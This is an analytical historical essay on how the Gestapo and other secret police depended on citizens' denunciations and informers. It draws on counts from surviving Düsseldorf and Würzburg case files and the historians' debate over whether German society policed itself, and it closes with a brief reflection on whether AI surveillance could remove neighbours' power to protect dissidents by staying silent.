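# Denunciation and Civilian Informers in Political Policing, and Whether AI Could Replace Them

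## What denunciation and informing are, and why political police need them

Political police, better known as secret police, are state forces whose main task is to find and suppress opposition to the regime. The best-known examples are the Gestapo in Nazi Germany, the security police of Stalin's Soviet Union and the Stasi in East Germany. All three took information from ordinary people, some of whom reported a neighbour once while others met an officer in secret for years. The three forces relied on this help to different degrees. The Gestapo was small and used many volunteers, while the Stasi had a very large professional staff as well as its informers.

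Political police need help from the public because the offences they pursue, unlike a burglary, often have no victim to report them. Unless the police happen to be listening, they learn of a joke about the leader, a friendship with the wrong person or an evening spent listening to foreign radio only if someone who was present tells them. The historian Bernward Dörner, in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation* (2001), lists Nazi laws that the authorities could hardly have enforced without reports from the public, including those on hostile remarks about the state and party, talk that undermined military morale, foreign broadcasts, contact with prisoners of war, and sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews. Police in present-day Russia face the same problem. OVD-Info's *Enemies of the state* (2022) reports that police arrested a woman at a Moscow nightclub on 22 March 2022 after someone called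 them, and that by then people were also informing on neighbours who hung anti-war symbols in their windows.

Ordinary police depend on the public too. In *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017), the sociologist Patrick Bergemann cites studies in which citizens prompted 70, 80 or even 90 per cent of police call-outs. But he argues that repressive states need more of this help because they regulate more of what people do. The historian Robert Gellately takes the same view in *Denunciation as a subject of historical research*.

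### Five ways the police learn of an offence

Information about a political offence can reach the police by five routes:

1. A denunciation, which is a report to an authority, made by someone not ordered to make it, accusing a named person of an offence or of disloyalty.
2. An informer's report. An informer is a civilian who supplies information repeatedly, usually in secret and under the direction of an officer (the handler).
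3. A report from someone whose post obliges them to make it, such as a civil servant, a party functionary or an employer.
4. A statement that officers extract from a suspect or witness under interrogation.
5. The police's own observation, which includes shadowing, searches and, more recently, cameras and software.

Denouncers and informers are useful to political police in different ways. The historian Klaus-Michael Mallmann, in *Social Penetration and Police Action*, describes denunciation as society using the state for its own ends and informing as the state using members of society for its ends. Denouncers told the Gestapo about loose talk and forbidden friendships, but they could seldom report underground groups, which hid from their neighbours. They noticed organised resistance mainly when it came into the open, as when a university caretaker in Munich caught members of the student group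 White Rose throwing leaflets. To get inside a conspiracy, the Gestapo needed someone the conspirators already trusted, so its informers were almost never outsiders in disguise. Many were communists or social democrats who had agreed to work for it to get out of detention. Heinrich Müller, later the head of the Gestapo, told a working conference in 1937 that the fight against communism would come to a standstill without informers.

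The duty to report varied from state to state. The sociologist Reinhard Mann notes in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion* (1979) that the German civil service law of January 1937 obliged officials to report anything that might endanger the Reich or the Nazi party, even if they learned of it off duty. Ordinary Germans had no such general duty. Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the security police, wanted a "people's information service" with penalties for those who kept quiet, but the regime dropped the plan in 1939 for fear of damaging national solidarity. Other states went further, and the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *A Little Swine*, gives Muscovite Russia and the Napoleonic penal code as examples of a legal duty to denounce. Such a law leaves almost no distinction between people who volunteer information and people who are obliged to give it.

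Once political police have one name, they can get many more through interrogation. *Das Schneeballsystem der Gestapo bei der Bekämpfung des Widerstandes* (2012), by Ulrich Eumann and Jascha März, examines 24 treason investigations by the Cologne Gestapo that put 275 people on trial. The Gestapo knew only 11.6 per cent of them on the day of the first report, and only about 2 per cent in the four largest cases. It found many of the others because arrested people named them, often under threats or violence.

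The Gestapo learned less from its own surveillance than its reputation suggests. Shadowing a suspect ties up several officers. Mallmann found that the Gestapo tried it only occasionally, late in an investigation, and that it failed very often.

One of the Cologne cases shows how one source of information could lead to another, which a table listing a single source per case could not capture. In late 1935 a woman whose husband had beaten her went to one of his communist comrades and threatened to expose the party's secret groups. An informer passed the story on. The Gestapo questioned her, arrested her husband and the comrade, then identified a third man and watched him for weeks. It found no more suspects until March 1936, when another informer, whom the exiled party leadership had just chosen to run the Cologne district, lured the outgoing leader and his successor into staged meetings. Interrogations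 then led the police to most of the others, and 62 people were eventually convicted.

### Where denunciation begins and ends

In *Accusatory Practices*, a volume they edited in 1997, Fitzpatrick and Gellately gave a working definition of denunciations as "spontaneous communications from individual citizens to the state", or to another authority such as a church. These communications accuse other citizens or officials of wrongdoing and call for punishment, openly or by implication.

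The definition of denunciation can be hard to apply. In *Comparative Horrors*, his review of the book, the historian Timothy Garton Ash describes a letter from a German theatre director. Garton Ash had written that a Dr Warmbier, a lecturer in Marxism-Leninism at Leipzig in the 1950s, "denounced" a friend of his, who then lost his place at the university. The director objected to the word. He wrote that Warmbier had no selfish motive because he was a communist acting on his beliefs, that his letter of criticism had not gone to an official body, and that it had not been decisive in the dismissal.

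A definition of denunciation has to include both selfish and sincere reports, because one based on motive would require historians to know what the writer really wanted. Bergemann observes that people who help a repressive state rarely state their reasons unless those reasons match the official ideology. The French revolutionaries did distinguish by motive, reserving *dénonciation* for the selfless unmasking of enemies and keeping the older word *délation* for self-interested informing to a tyrant. Fitzpatrick points to similar pairs of approving and contemptuous words in Russian and English.

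The recipient of a denunciation is no easier to define. Mann found that some people in Düsseldorf never contacted the Gestapo themselves. They told a man collecting for the party's welfare organisation, he told his superior, and the superior wrote to the police. The remark to the collector probably has to count as a denunciation, because every office under the regime passed such things on.

A person who makes an accusation does not control what the authorities do with it. Dörner stresses how much the Nazi regime itself contributed to the consequences of denunciation. Within days of the Nazi takeover, Germans could be reported for remarks they had previously been free to make, and the state took an interest in gossip that would once have led nowhere. Later, a report did not even need to allege an act. Telling the police where a Jew was hiding from deportation was enough to put him in danger.

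The word "spontaneous" is also questionable. Janssens (2020) argues in *'It's Not Gossip, It's True'*, a study of police archives from the Guatemalan civil war, that some people denounced others to survive. Nobody ordered them to do it, but it would be odd to say they acted freely. Whistle-blowing, in which an insider exposes misconduct, is a different borderline case because it fits the definition's wording quite well but most people admire it.

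### What it would mean for citizens to be the foundation

The idea that political policing rested on the public's cooperation combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that citizens' reports began a large share of cases, the second is that the police could not have replaced those reports from other sources, and the third is that policing would have broken down if people had stopped reporting.

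The share of Gestapo cases that began with private reports is the easiest measure to count, but it depends heavily on the offence, so a single figure for the whole Gestapo combines very different kinds of work. In the regional studies that Mallmann summarises, private reports led to 55 to 80 per cent of charges for hostile remarks, listening to foreign radio and forbidden contacts, whereas treason cases relied far more on informers.

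Such counts also have a deeper problem, because police files record only the offences that people reported. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a punishable joke in front of witnesses. If witnesses report 20 of them, the police open 20 files, and if witnesses report 500, the police open 500. Every file begins with a denunciation in both cases, so the share is 100 per cent whether nearly everybody kept quiet or half the jokers were turned in. A historian who reads only the files will conclude that the whole population consisted of denouncers, and Dörner thinks that this has happened to some of his colleagues. The Gestapo counted 17,168 reports of hostile remarks in 1937, and he argues that hundreds of thousands of other such remarks went unreported. The larger number is necessarily an inference, but it is hard to doubt in a country of more than 65 million people. He adds that silence was not necessarily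 opposition. Some witnesses agreed with what they had heard, while others feared revenge or the contempt of their neighbours.

The files also omit some of the citizens who did inform. Many Düsseldorf files open with a stock phrase saying that the office "has learned" something. Where Mann found no other source, he had to count the case under the Gestapo's own observations, a category that also included its informers. A third of the citizens' reports he could identify had come through local Nazi organisations, so others are probably recorded under those organisations' names. He therefore thought that citizens had started at least a third of all cases, not the quarter shown in his table. Eumann and März likewise found that the files often leave out who gave the first tip. Interrogation records also don't show when a suspect hesitated or refused to answer. So the files probably understate the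 public's part in the cases the police opened, but they greatly overstate how ready people were to report what they heard.

No count can settle whether other sources could have replaced denunciations, since that depends on cases that never happened. Interrogation cannot start an investigation, because the police first need someone to arrest. Officials see only what goes on around them. The Gestapo could not have watched people on any large scale in Prussia in 1935, when by Mallmann's figures it had one officer for every 25,000 people. It is therefore hard to see how the police could have learned of a remark made at a kitchen table unless a guest repeated it. A formal model in *Denunciations in autocratic regimes* supports this view. In the model, a state tries to tell loyal citizens from disloyal ones. Citizens know things about their peers and choose whether to denounce them, and the state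 then decides whether to investigate and whom to punish. Encouraging denunciation works when the regime is fairly popular and disloyal people are hard to identify. Denunciations would probably be worth less to the state if it could easily identify disloyal people some other way.

Police do not need every report they receive. They may already want a case and welcome a letter that lets them open it. In Meduza's *The state encourages it* (2024), the researcher Ilya Utekhin says denunciations are convenient in Russia because they let the authorities refer to "signals" from citizens. The file in such a case begins with a denunciation, but this does not show that the police depended on it.

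If people stop informing, the effect depends greatly on how many stop. Dörner argues that the Nazi regime needed only a sizeable minority of willing reporters, enough that anyone in a group had to reckon with one. If each listener reports a forbidden remark with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ listeners reports it is $1-(1-p)^n$. If a man grumbles to 120 different people in a year and 2 per cent of listeners report such remarks, his chance of being reported is about 91 per cent. If half of those reporters stop, it is still about 70 per cent. People choose their listeners, which lowers the risk, but making them choose so carefully is part of what the police want. A partial refusal may therefore protect many individuals while leaving the regime quite safe, whereas a refusal by nearly everyone could threaten it.

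Artificial intelligence might supply the information that political police have had to get from people. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in 1548 and translated by Harry Kurz in 1942, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked his readers where a tyrant gets "enough eyes to spy upon you", and so many arms to beat them with, if they do not provide them. Soldiers can stop a ruler by refusing to fire, even when he knows exactly who his opponents are, and neighbours can stop one who has plenty of soldiers by not telling him where to send them. If rule has needed the help of many people, a machine that finds dissidents without the neighbours' help removes their power to protect people by staying silent, even if a human officer still makes every arrest. Replacing the soldiers would remove the check of their refusal, but the ruler would still have to find out whom to arrest.

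## How cases reached the Gestapo: counts from the surviving files

The Gestapo had few officers for the number of people it policed. Its last surviving strength report gives a total of 31,374 on 1 January 1944, and Mallmann points out that they worked across almost all of occupied Europe. Otto Ohlendorf, who had run the SS's domestic intelligence service, estimated about 30,000 at the Nuremberg trials. He agreed that a considerable share of them did purely administrative work, according to testimony reproduced on the French history website PHDN. The number who could investigate anyone was therefore a good deal smaller.

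Staffing varied by region. Saxony had one officer for about 10,500 people in 1936 and 1937, more than twice the density of Prussia in 1935. The Düsseldorf government district, which included Duisburg, Essen and Wuppertal, had about 3.5 million inhabitants. In *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, the historian J. Ryan Stackhouse uses a staff list from June 1935 that names 170 officers there, or about one for every 21,400 people. Most were career policemen, and 83 per cent had come from a state police force. The Duisburg office peaked at 38 officers in December 1937, but by September 1941 it was down to 20, with two support staff, because the Gestapo had sent men to the occupied territories.

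Informers did not make up the shortage. Mallmann found that the Nuremberg-Fürth office, which covered 2.7 million people, had only 80 to 100 informers in 1943 and 1944. The Frankfurt office had around 100, and Saarbrücken had 50 in 1939. All three offices had more officers than informers.

Large sets of Gestapo case files survive from only a few regional offices. Historians have relied above all on those from Düsseldorf, Würzburg (which covered Lower Franconia) and the Palatinate. *Soziale Kontrolle im NS-Regime* (Ruckenbiel 2003) traces the history of the Düsseldorf collection, which has about 72,000 files on individuals. Bombs damaged the office in the summer of 1943. In October 1944 the Gestapo moved most of the files to a factory in Westphalia, and in early 1945 it reportedly spent days burning others. American soldiers seized the collection, destroyed part of it and passed the rest to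 the British, who gave it to the state archive in 1952. An index to the files lists more than the archive now holds, but the gap is under 3 per cent. The wartime losses were probably larger, since Mann estimated that about 70 per cent of the files survived.

### Mann's 825 Düsseldorf cases

Mann took 825 cases from the city of Düsseldorf, from 1933 to 1944, and recorded what had prompted the Gestapo to act in each. He could also read the court files for about a quarter of them.

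| How the Gestapo learned of the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the population | 213 | 26% |
| Other control organisations | 139 | 17% |
| The Gestapo's own observation and its informers | 127 | 15% |
| Statements under interrogation | 110 | 13% |
| Local and state authorities | 57 | 7% |
| Nazi organisations | 52 | 6% |
| Firms | 24 | 3% |
| Unknown | 103 | 13% |

Reports from the population were the largest single source, but they started only about one case in four. Other control organisations (such as the SS's intelligence service), the authorities and the Nazi organisations together started more, with 248 cases, or 30 per cent. The Gestapo's own observation accounts for at most 15 per cent, and we can't tell how much of that actually came from informers.

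Mann thought that citizens had started at least a third of the cases, because the files often name a party office or open with a stock phrase when the tip came from a citizen. Half of the reports he could identify were oral, so the original speaker could easily go unrecorded. His estimate does not require much hidden reporting. A third of the 825 cases is 275, which is 62 more than the 213 in his table. The table attributes another 179 cases to Nazi organisations and the Gestapo's own observation, and citizens would need to have started only about a third of these. Even if they had started all 179, their share would have been 48 per cent.

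Some case files with vague openings that look like a neighbour's tip may instead conceal the Gestapo's own surveillance. Ruckenbiel cites an instruction in the Düsseldorf files that officers should not mention telephone tapping or the opening of letters, and should write of "confidential findings" instead. Mann's "at least a third" is plausible but remains an estimate.

A bigger problem is how Mann chose his cases. He called the 825 a sample, and Gellately and others treated his percentages as representative of the Düsseldorf Gestapo's work. Ruckenbiel, who later prepared a guide to Mann's data, found that only some of the cases were drawn at random. For other groups, Mann took every case or followed the links from one suspect to the next. The archive's record of the data, *The Sociology of Resistance against National Socialism* (1990), confirms that he used this "snowball" method for part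 of the sample. Ruckenbiel thinks the methods suited Mann's purpose of studying resistance, but that most of the resulting totals are hardly usable as they stand.

The snowball method probably lowered the share of citizens' reports, because a member of a communist cell leads a researcher to the whole cell, while someone who grumbled alone in a bar leads to nobody else. The archive record also describes the 825 units as persons. If a neighbour's tip leads to one arrest and the prisoner then names ten comrades, a count by person shows one denunciation and ten statements under interrogation, although the police would have found none of the eleven without the neighbour. A count by investigation shows one case that began with a denunciation. Both counts are valid, but the 26 per cent figure depends on which one the researcher uses.

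### How the reports arrived

Of Mann's 213 reports, 110 were oral (52 per cent) and 71 were written (33 per cent). Only seven were anonymous, and the files do not show how the remaining 25 arrived. So the authorities usually knew the denouncer's name in this sample. Similarly, in Ruckenbiel's later study of political dissent, anonymous and confidential reports together made up 6 per cent of the 241 reports from citizens. In the confidential ones, the Gestapo usually knew the source but kept the name out of the investigation, and occasionally the source was one of its regular informers.

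Ruckenbiel also recorded where people first took their accusations. In Düsseldorf, 43 per cent of 150 reports went directly to the Gestapo or to related bodies such as the SS and military counter-intelligence. Another 21 per cent went to the Nazi party and its branches, and 18 per cent to the ordinary police, mayors and district officials. In the two rural districts he studied, Geldern and Kleve, people went more often to the party (32 per cent) and the police (21 per cent) than to the secret police (14 per cent). The Gestapo had a smaller presence in the countryside, which probably explains most of the difference.

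Block wardens, the lowest officials in the party hierarchy, each kept watch on 40 to 60 households, and Düsseldorf had 3,450 party blocks in 1938. Yet Ruckenbiel found that wardens very rarely passed on an accusation in these files. Local branch leaders, who were far fewer, did so 14 times, and cell leaders, who ranked between the two, did so six times. He suggests that wardens sometimes sent would-be denouncers on to the branch leader. Residents also knew who their warden was, so a friend or fellow lodger was more likely to hear something punishable. One man Ruckenbiel interviewed recalled that it was best to keep quiet around the warden.

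The party did not forward every report to the Gestapo. In December 1938 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party, had to forbid its offices to carry out investigations that were the Gestapo's job. Ruckenbiel draws on work on the Lippe region by the historian Gisela Diewald-Kerkmann, who suspects that local party leaders often investigated reports themselves. They could then drop the matter, or punish the accused by getting him fired or writing a damning assessment of his politics. Such a denunciation could ruin someone without producing a Gestapo file, so a count based on those files will miss it.

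### The peak in 1941

The number of citizens' reports in Mann's sample rose from 1939, peaked in 1941 and fell rapidly from 1942. Mann thought the rise seemed to reflect Heydrich's 1939 appeal for the population to be more watchful. New offences, which gave people more to report, are at least as likely a cause. Dörner notes that the regime issued its decree against listening to foreign radio on 1 September 1939 and banned contact with prisoners of war that November.

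The fall is harder to interpret. Germans may have become less willing to help once the war was going badly, but Mann himself warned that Düsseldorf was emptying. By 1944 the city had about 290,000 inhabitants, little more than half its 1939 population, so a drop of just under half in reports over those years would have left the rate per head unchanged. In Ruckenbiel's judgement, files from the end of the war were also the most likely to disappear. Offices such as Duisburg had lost staff who might otherwise have opened cases. According to Stackhouse, the Gestapo also shifted towards policing foreign forced workers and pursued far fewer cases against German critics, though a much larger proportion of those cases involved capital charges.

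Mallmann concludes from studies of Lower Franconia, the Saarland, Krefeld and Schleswig-Holstein that denunciations for certain offences, such as hostile remarks and contact with foreigners, did not decline after the war turned against Germany, but peaked in 1943 and 1944. Mann's sample, by contrast, mixes all kinds of cases. The Düsseldorf decline therefore isn't good evidence that Germans in general stopped denouncing one another after 1941.

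### Why the share depends on the offence

Citizens' reports started far more than a quarter of the cases in which people committed the offence in front of friends, neighbours or workmates. Ruckenbiel studied only dissent with no link to an organisation. He drew 331 cases from the Gestapo files for the city of Düsseldorf and the districts of Geldern and Kleve. The archive had indexed these cases under "opposition" or "treachery", the regime's term for hostile remarks. Citizens started 241 of them, or 73 per cent. Institutions supplied the information in 54 cases, and the source of the other 36 is unknown.

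This is compatible with Mann's 26 per cent, because the share across all cases is an average of the shares for each kind of offence, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose that 30 per cent of a police office's cases concern unorganised dissent, and that citizens start 73 per cent of those but only 6 per cent of the rest. The overall share is then $0.3 \times 0.73 + 0.7 \times 0.06 \approx 0.26$. The 6 per cent is invented, but the 30 per cent is plausible, since the two index headings account for about 1,500 cards in an index that covers some 5,000 Düsseldorf files. Another 1,050 cards concern the Communist Party alone, and for those cases the Gestapo relied much more on informers and interrogation.

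Ruckenbiel's figure probably overstates the citizens' share somewhat, because he counted only files on named people. This excludes investigations in which the police never found a suspect, such as those into anonymous slogans on walls. Someone who reports a remark can usually name the speaker, so cases that began with a citizen's report were less likely to be excluded.

In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), Gellately found a similarly high share in cases of "race defilement", the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews. Reports from the population started 57 per cent of these cases in the Würzburg files from 1933 to 1945. The Gestapo could not watch couples in private, and couples had strong reasons to hide their relationships. Most people who found out lived close by or had a personal interest in the relationship.

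Some information could come only from an acquaintance, as in a Frankfurt case that Mallmann takes from the recollections of the head of the local Gestapo's Jewish section. A judge was friendly with two Jewish girls, and his jealous wife asked the Gestapo to deport them so that he could no longer see them. Neither the Gestapo, the residents' registration office nor the national association to which Jews had to belong had a record of the girls as Jews. The Gestapo learned of them only because the wife reported them, and it deported them with the next transport.

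Gellately later sampled files from the Palatinate, Lower Franconia and the Rhine-Ruhr area on forbidden contact with Polish workers, whom the regime had brought to Germany in large numbers and wanted to keep apart from Germans. According to a University of Oregon course page that presents his counts, voluntary denunciations were the largest single source of information in almost all of the three regions. None of the cases came from direct observation by the Gestapo. One would expect this, because the friendships formed on farms and in factories, where other people saw the couple every day and officers rarely came.

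Like unreported hostile remarks, couples whom nobody reported left no file, so we can't use Gellately's percentages to work out what proportion of Germans who knew of such a couple went to the police. The next section covers historians' disagreement about how much these counts reveal about the population as a whole.

### Who reported, and why

Mann also classified the 213 reports by motive. He judged 80 (37 per cent) to be private and 50 (24 per cent) political, meaning that the writer seemed to be acting out of loyalty to the regime. The files contained too little to judge the other 83 (39 per cent). Of the private cases, 28 arose from quarrels between people in the same building, 15 from family rows, six from business rivalry, five from disputes at work, seven from other money matters and 19 from other private causes. The accuser and the accused almost always seemed to belong to the same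 social class, which fits with disputes among people who lived or worked side by side. Many of the private accusations were knowingly false.

Mann concluded that people mainly used the Gestapo to settle conflicts of their own, and Mallmann reads the wider evidence the same way. Of the 130 reports with a known motive, 62 per cent were private and the rest political. But the motive is unknown for another 83 reports, a larger group than either of those. Depending on how many of the 83 were private, the private share of all 213 reports could be anywhere from 38 to 77 per cent.

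The known motives are not equally reliable either. A man under Gestapo questioning had every reason to mention that his accuser owed him money or wanted his flat, while the accuser had every reason to leave this out and write as a loyal citizen. A private motive therefore tends to appear in a file because somebody raised it during the investigation, whereas loyalty may be only what the denouncer professed. Many denouncers must have had both motives. A tenant could hate the man upstairs and also believe that enemies of Hitler belonged in prison, but Mann's table records only one motive per report.

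The files show fairly clearly that women were a minority of denouncers. In regional counts collected by Dörner, women made up about 16 per cent of people who reported hostile remarks in Krefeld, 19 per cent in Lower Franconia and 25 per cent in the Palatinate. Studies of a wider range of political cases found 25 per cent in the Cologne area and 12 per cent in Lippe. Women also made up about 17 per cent of the denouncers whose reports led to proceedings before the People's Court, the regime's main court for treason. The regional counts contradict the belief that denunciation was typically female, which gained ground in Germany through works such as the psychologist Helga Schubert's *Judasfrauen* (1990). The book consists of ten chosen case histories of women who denounced others, so it can't show how common such denunciations were.

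Dörner notes that men predominated even in reports of remarks made in private homes, where women were present at least as often. He therefore argues that men did not report more simply because they spent more time in bars and workplaces, where they heard more political talk. He suggests that wives may have left it to the head of the household to go to the authorities. If so, some of the reports under a man's name began with what a woman had heard, and the counts understate women's part by an unknown amount.

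Dörner also limits his finding to offences of speech. Mallmann and Gerhard Paul had described denunciation within the family as a female domain, with few exceptions. Dörner doubts this for political remarks, but allows that the balance between men and women might be quite different for "race defilement" and for contact with foreign workers.

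## Did German society police itself? The thesis and its critics

Gellately concluded from the many denunciations in the Würzburg files that German society had policed itself. He said so in a lecture in Berlin in February 1994, which Dörner quotes. On this view, a small Gestapo could control a large country because Germans largely watched one another and told the authorities what they saw. Gellately accepted that the Gestapo was an instrument of domination, but he argued that it grew out of German society and could not have worked without citizens' continuing cooperation. Mallmann and Gerhard Paul quote him on this point in their chapter of Crew's *Nazism and German Society, 1933-1945* (1994).

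Gellately argued against the older view that an all-knowing secret police held down a frightened population. Nazi propaganda had encouraged this view from the start. In August 1933 a Kiel newspaper announced that the state police saw, heard and knew everything, when by Mallmann's count the branch for the whole district had about 25 staff. Exiled opponents believed it too. Franz Vogt, who led a group of exiled mineworkers in Amsterdam, wrote in 1936 that one had to assume at least one informer for every 12 to 15 workers in each factory. After the war the view suited many Germans because it seemed to excuse them for having gone along with the regime. Times Higher Education's *The Gestapo*, a review of a later book on the subject, says few historians still accept it.

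### Mallmann and Paul's stronger version

Mallmann and Paul went further than Gellately. They described the Gestapo as understaffed and over-bureaucratic, and its omniscience as a myth. In 1935 the Hanover office had 42 employees and the Bremen office 44, while Würzburg had only 28 officials for all of Lower Franconia. Saarbrücken was unusually well staffed, with 171 people in July 1938, but most did office work, and by the autumn of 1941 it had only 96 employees, 25 of them administrators and clerks. The Saarbrücken office also waited more than three years for Berlin's permission to buy one modern wire-tapping system. Mallmann and Paul concluded that officers seldom found their own suspects. They mostly collected reports from elsewhere and decided which to act on, and without the public and the state administration they would have been almost blind.

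Mallmann and Paul argue that this weakness made the Gestapo more violent, because officers who lacked the time or skill to gather evidence could beat a confession out of a suspect or send him to a concentration camp without a trial.

Their version also counts informers as part of society's contribution. They write that the workers' opposition was mostly eliminated from within its own ranks. But officers often threatened a communist prisoner with a camp and then sent him back to spy on his friends, and it is odd to call that society policing itself. The description fits denouncers much better, since they usually had a choice. Mallmann gives the example of Helene Schwärzel, who recognised Carl Goerdeler, a fugitive member of the conspiracy against Hitler, in a country inn and reported him. Nobody would have prosecuted her for not reporting him.

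### How many Germans denounced anyone?

Dörner objects that the thesis attributes the behavior of a minority to a whole society. His main evidence is the gap between the 17,168 reports made under the law against malicious speech in 1937 and the far larger number of remarks that nobody reported. Mallmann cites the same number of reports as a sign of how willing Germans were to inform.

The number is small relative to the population, at about one report for every 3,800 people. If a different 17,168 people had made such a report in each of the regime's twelve years, the total would have been about 206,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of the population. People probably also reported only a small share of the punishable remarks they heard. If Germans made 500,000 such remarks in front of witnesses in 1937, witnesses reported about 3 per cent of them, and if they made two million, less than 1 per cent.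 Nobody knows how many remarks there were, but Dörner thinks the total ran into the millions over the whole period.

These calculations leave out other offences and accusations that party offices handled themselves, so the number of denouncers was certainly higher than the 1937 figure. But even ten times that figure would have been about 3 per cent of the population.

A defender of the thesis can reply that a society can police itself even if most of its members do not take part, since Dörner himself accepts that a minority was enough to keep everyone careful. "Self-policing" therefore describes reasonably well how the police learned about private talk, but it misleadingly suggests that most Germans took part.

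Dörner dislikes Paul's related term "denunciation society" for a similar reason. No known society has been free of denunciation, and nobody has said how common it must be for the term to apply. He also expects, based on the numbers, that even if most people in a future dictatorship refused to inform, those who did inform would be enough to keep it secure. He thinks the only real remedy is to prevent or overthrow the dictatorship.

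### Who turned gossip into a crime?

Dörner also objects that the thesis neglects the state's role in making ordinary complaints punishable. When the regime fell in 1945, people could no longer denounce someone for listening to foreign radio. The amount of denunciation therefore depended heavily on the law, regardless of Germans' character.

Penalties may also have mattered. In *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, Stackhouse gives harsher sentences as one reason Germans in the Düsseldorf district reported fewer critics after 1940. By 1944, about a quarter of the cases against critics there involved defeatism, which could carry the death penalty. Presumably some people who were willing to send a neighbour to prison for a few months did not want him executed.

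Mallmann answers that the regime received far more denunciations than it had asked for. It even publicly criticised people who reported others anonymously or maliciously, and in Giessen alone the daily press printed 17 articles against the practice. This surplus is hard to explain by pressure from above alone. Dörner does not really deny this, since he says that the regime never ran short of denouncers. The two views are compatible because the state made joking a crime, but people who heard a joke chose whether to report it.

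### Selective terror

The historian Eric Johnson objects that the thesis gives the Gestapo too small a part in choosing its victims. In *Nazi Terror* (1999), he argues from files in Krefeld and Cologne that the terror was selective and rarely touched most ordinary Germans. Against communists and Jews, the Gestapo acted on its own initiative and did not need a neighbour's complaint.

The Krefeld figures show how uneven the persecution was. Jews were less than 1 per cent of Germany's population in 1933. Yet they made up 16 per cent of the people in Johnson's Krefeld cases from 1933 to 1939 and 31 per cent from 1940 to 1945, according to the University of Oregon's *Social Characteristics of Defendants in the Krefeld Gestapo Case Files, 1933-1945*.

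These percentages do not prove that the police took the initiative, because denouncers could have singled out Jews too. A history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Denunciations aid understaffed police* (2009) reports that they did, and that more than two-fifths of the pre-war cases against Jews in Krefeld began with a denunciation, a much higher share than in other cases. Gellately's defenders can fairly cite this figure, but more than half of these cases may have begun in some other way, and the Gestapo had great power over how they ended. Courts decided only about 16 per cent of the cases against Jews, while in over two-fifths the Gestapo put people in concentration camps or "protective custody", its term for detention without trial.

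The historian Norbert Frei adds that most Germans needed little policing before the war. In *¿Miedo a la Gestapo?* (1996) he argues that the regime was so popular that just knowing the Gestapo existed was enough of a threat. Its violence fell mainly on people the Nazis excluded from the national community, such as Jews, Roma, homosexuals and those they called "asocial". He also doubts that punishing relationships between Jews and non-Jews, the subject of much of Gellately's evidence, was essential to the regime's survival. If he is right, neighbours who informed could have been indispensable to that kind of persecution without keeping Hitler in power.

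Frei's point is strongest for the years before the war. He says himself that after the German defeat at Stalingrad, doubts about victory grew and the Gestapo used increasingly brutal measures against Germans who voiced them.

### What officers did with an accusation

Even when a citizen started a case, officers decided whether to pursue it. Stackhouse's *Enemies of the People* (2021) examines this "selective enforcement" through hundreds of Gestapo files. The Gestapo could map and infiltrate an organisation, but it could not monitor everyone who might grumble. His chapter *Discovering Offences, 1935–1943* explains that it did not want to, because general suspicion would have reduced support for the regime. Since many denouncers had mixed motives and offered weak evidence, officers investigated their claims carefully.

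The outcome of a case depended greatly on who the accused was. Between 1939 and 1942, as Stackhouse describes in *Enforcing People's Community, 1939–1942*, a supporter of the regime who had complained in a weak moment, then apologised and cooperated, usually got a warning. Someone who called for a change of government or turned others against Nazism faced the courts. The Gestapo resolved twice as many cases in these years, while the state prosecutors' workload fell by a third. Later in the war, according to another chapter of *Enemies of the People*, local party officials gained the authority to investigate criticism and warn minor offenders themselves.

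Prosecutors could be just as selective. In 1937 an SS officer reported the novelist Ricarda Huch, who had told him in private that she used to love the German people but now despised them, and that the Jews were much better human beings. The prosecutor in Weimar wanted to charge her. His superior refused because Huch was 74 and internationally known, and a trial would have invited criticism from abroad. Dörner cites the case from the justice ministry's records.

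Officers could also make a case end worse than the law required. On 3 March 1937, two of them tried to arrest a woman in the People's Court in Berlin just after the judges had acquitted her for lack of evidence. The judge objected, so they arrested her two days later. According to Stackhouse, the minister of justice accepted the Gestapo's argument that the arrest was meant to prevent crime, which was the Gestapo's responsibility, rather than to punish it, which was the court's.

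Selective enforcement seriously weakens any claim that denouncers controlled the Gestapo, because citizens could bring someone to its attention but could not make officers send him to a camp. It is less damaging to the claim that the Gestapo depended on denouncers, since officers could only choose among the cases they knew about. A warning could also deter people much as a punishment would. A man whom the police had questioned about a joke knew that one of his listeners had probably reported him, and he would be more careful in future.

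### Help from the party and the state

Frei and Dörner both think that Mallmann and Paul made too much of the Gestapo's small staff. Frei asks how anyone can tell whether 40 people in a local office is many or few. He also complains that these studies treat the Gestapo as unchanging. The staff in the Düsseldorf district, for example, seem to have grown from 170 in June 1935 to 281 in March 1937, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

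Dörner argues that the payroll leaves out most of the people who worked for the Gestapo in practice. Every public authority and party organisation had to report hostile behaviour to it. These offices also made denunciation easier, because people could take complaints to a familiar local official. By Stackhouse's count in *Discovering Offences, 1935–1943*, party officials themselves reported a fifth of the critics.

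Mallmann and Paul call the information the Gestapo got from registration offices, labour offices, the railways, the post office and the ordinary police indispensable, but they also found that it was not always forthcoming. In 1942 the head of the Saarbrücken Gestapo complained of a constant "guerrilla war" with the local police, some of whom resented having to run his errands.

The disagreement is partly about who counts as society. A local party official who reported the man next door was acting both as a neighbour and as part of the regime. Counting him as a neighbour makes Germany look more self-policing, while counting him as part of the regime makes the Gestapo look larger. Either way, 40 officers with access to every town hall and party branch could do far more than the same number working alone.

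### The answer changes with the offence

The self-policing thesis best fits cases of casual speech. In Saarbrücken, 87.5 per cent of malicious-speech cases began with reports from people such as publicans, customers, workmates and relatives, while official bodies such as the post office and local police supplied only 8 per cent.

The self-policing thesis also fits cases of forbidden relationships well. Mallmann and Paul note that only one of Gellately's Würzburg cases came from the Gestapo's own observation. The police needed less help when their targets met in known places. In the Palatinate and Lower Franconia, which had no real homosexual subculture, officers depended on accusations and confessions to find homosexual men. In the Düsseldorf district they could raid well-known bars and meeting places, and ambitious young officers did so to improve their arrest records.

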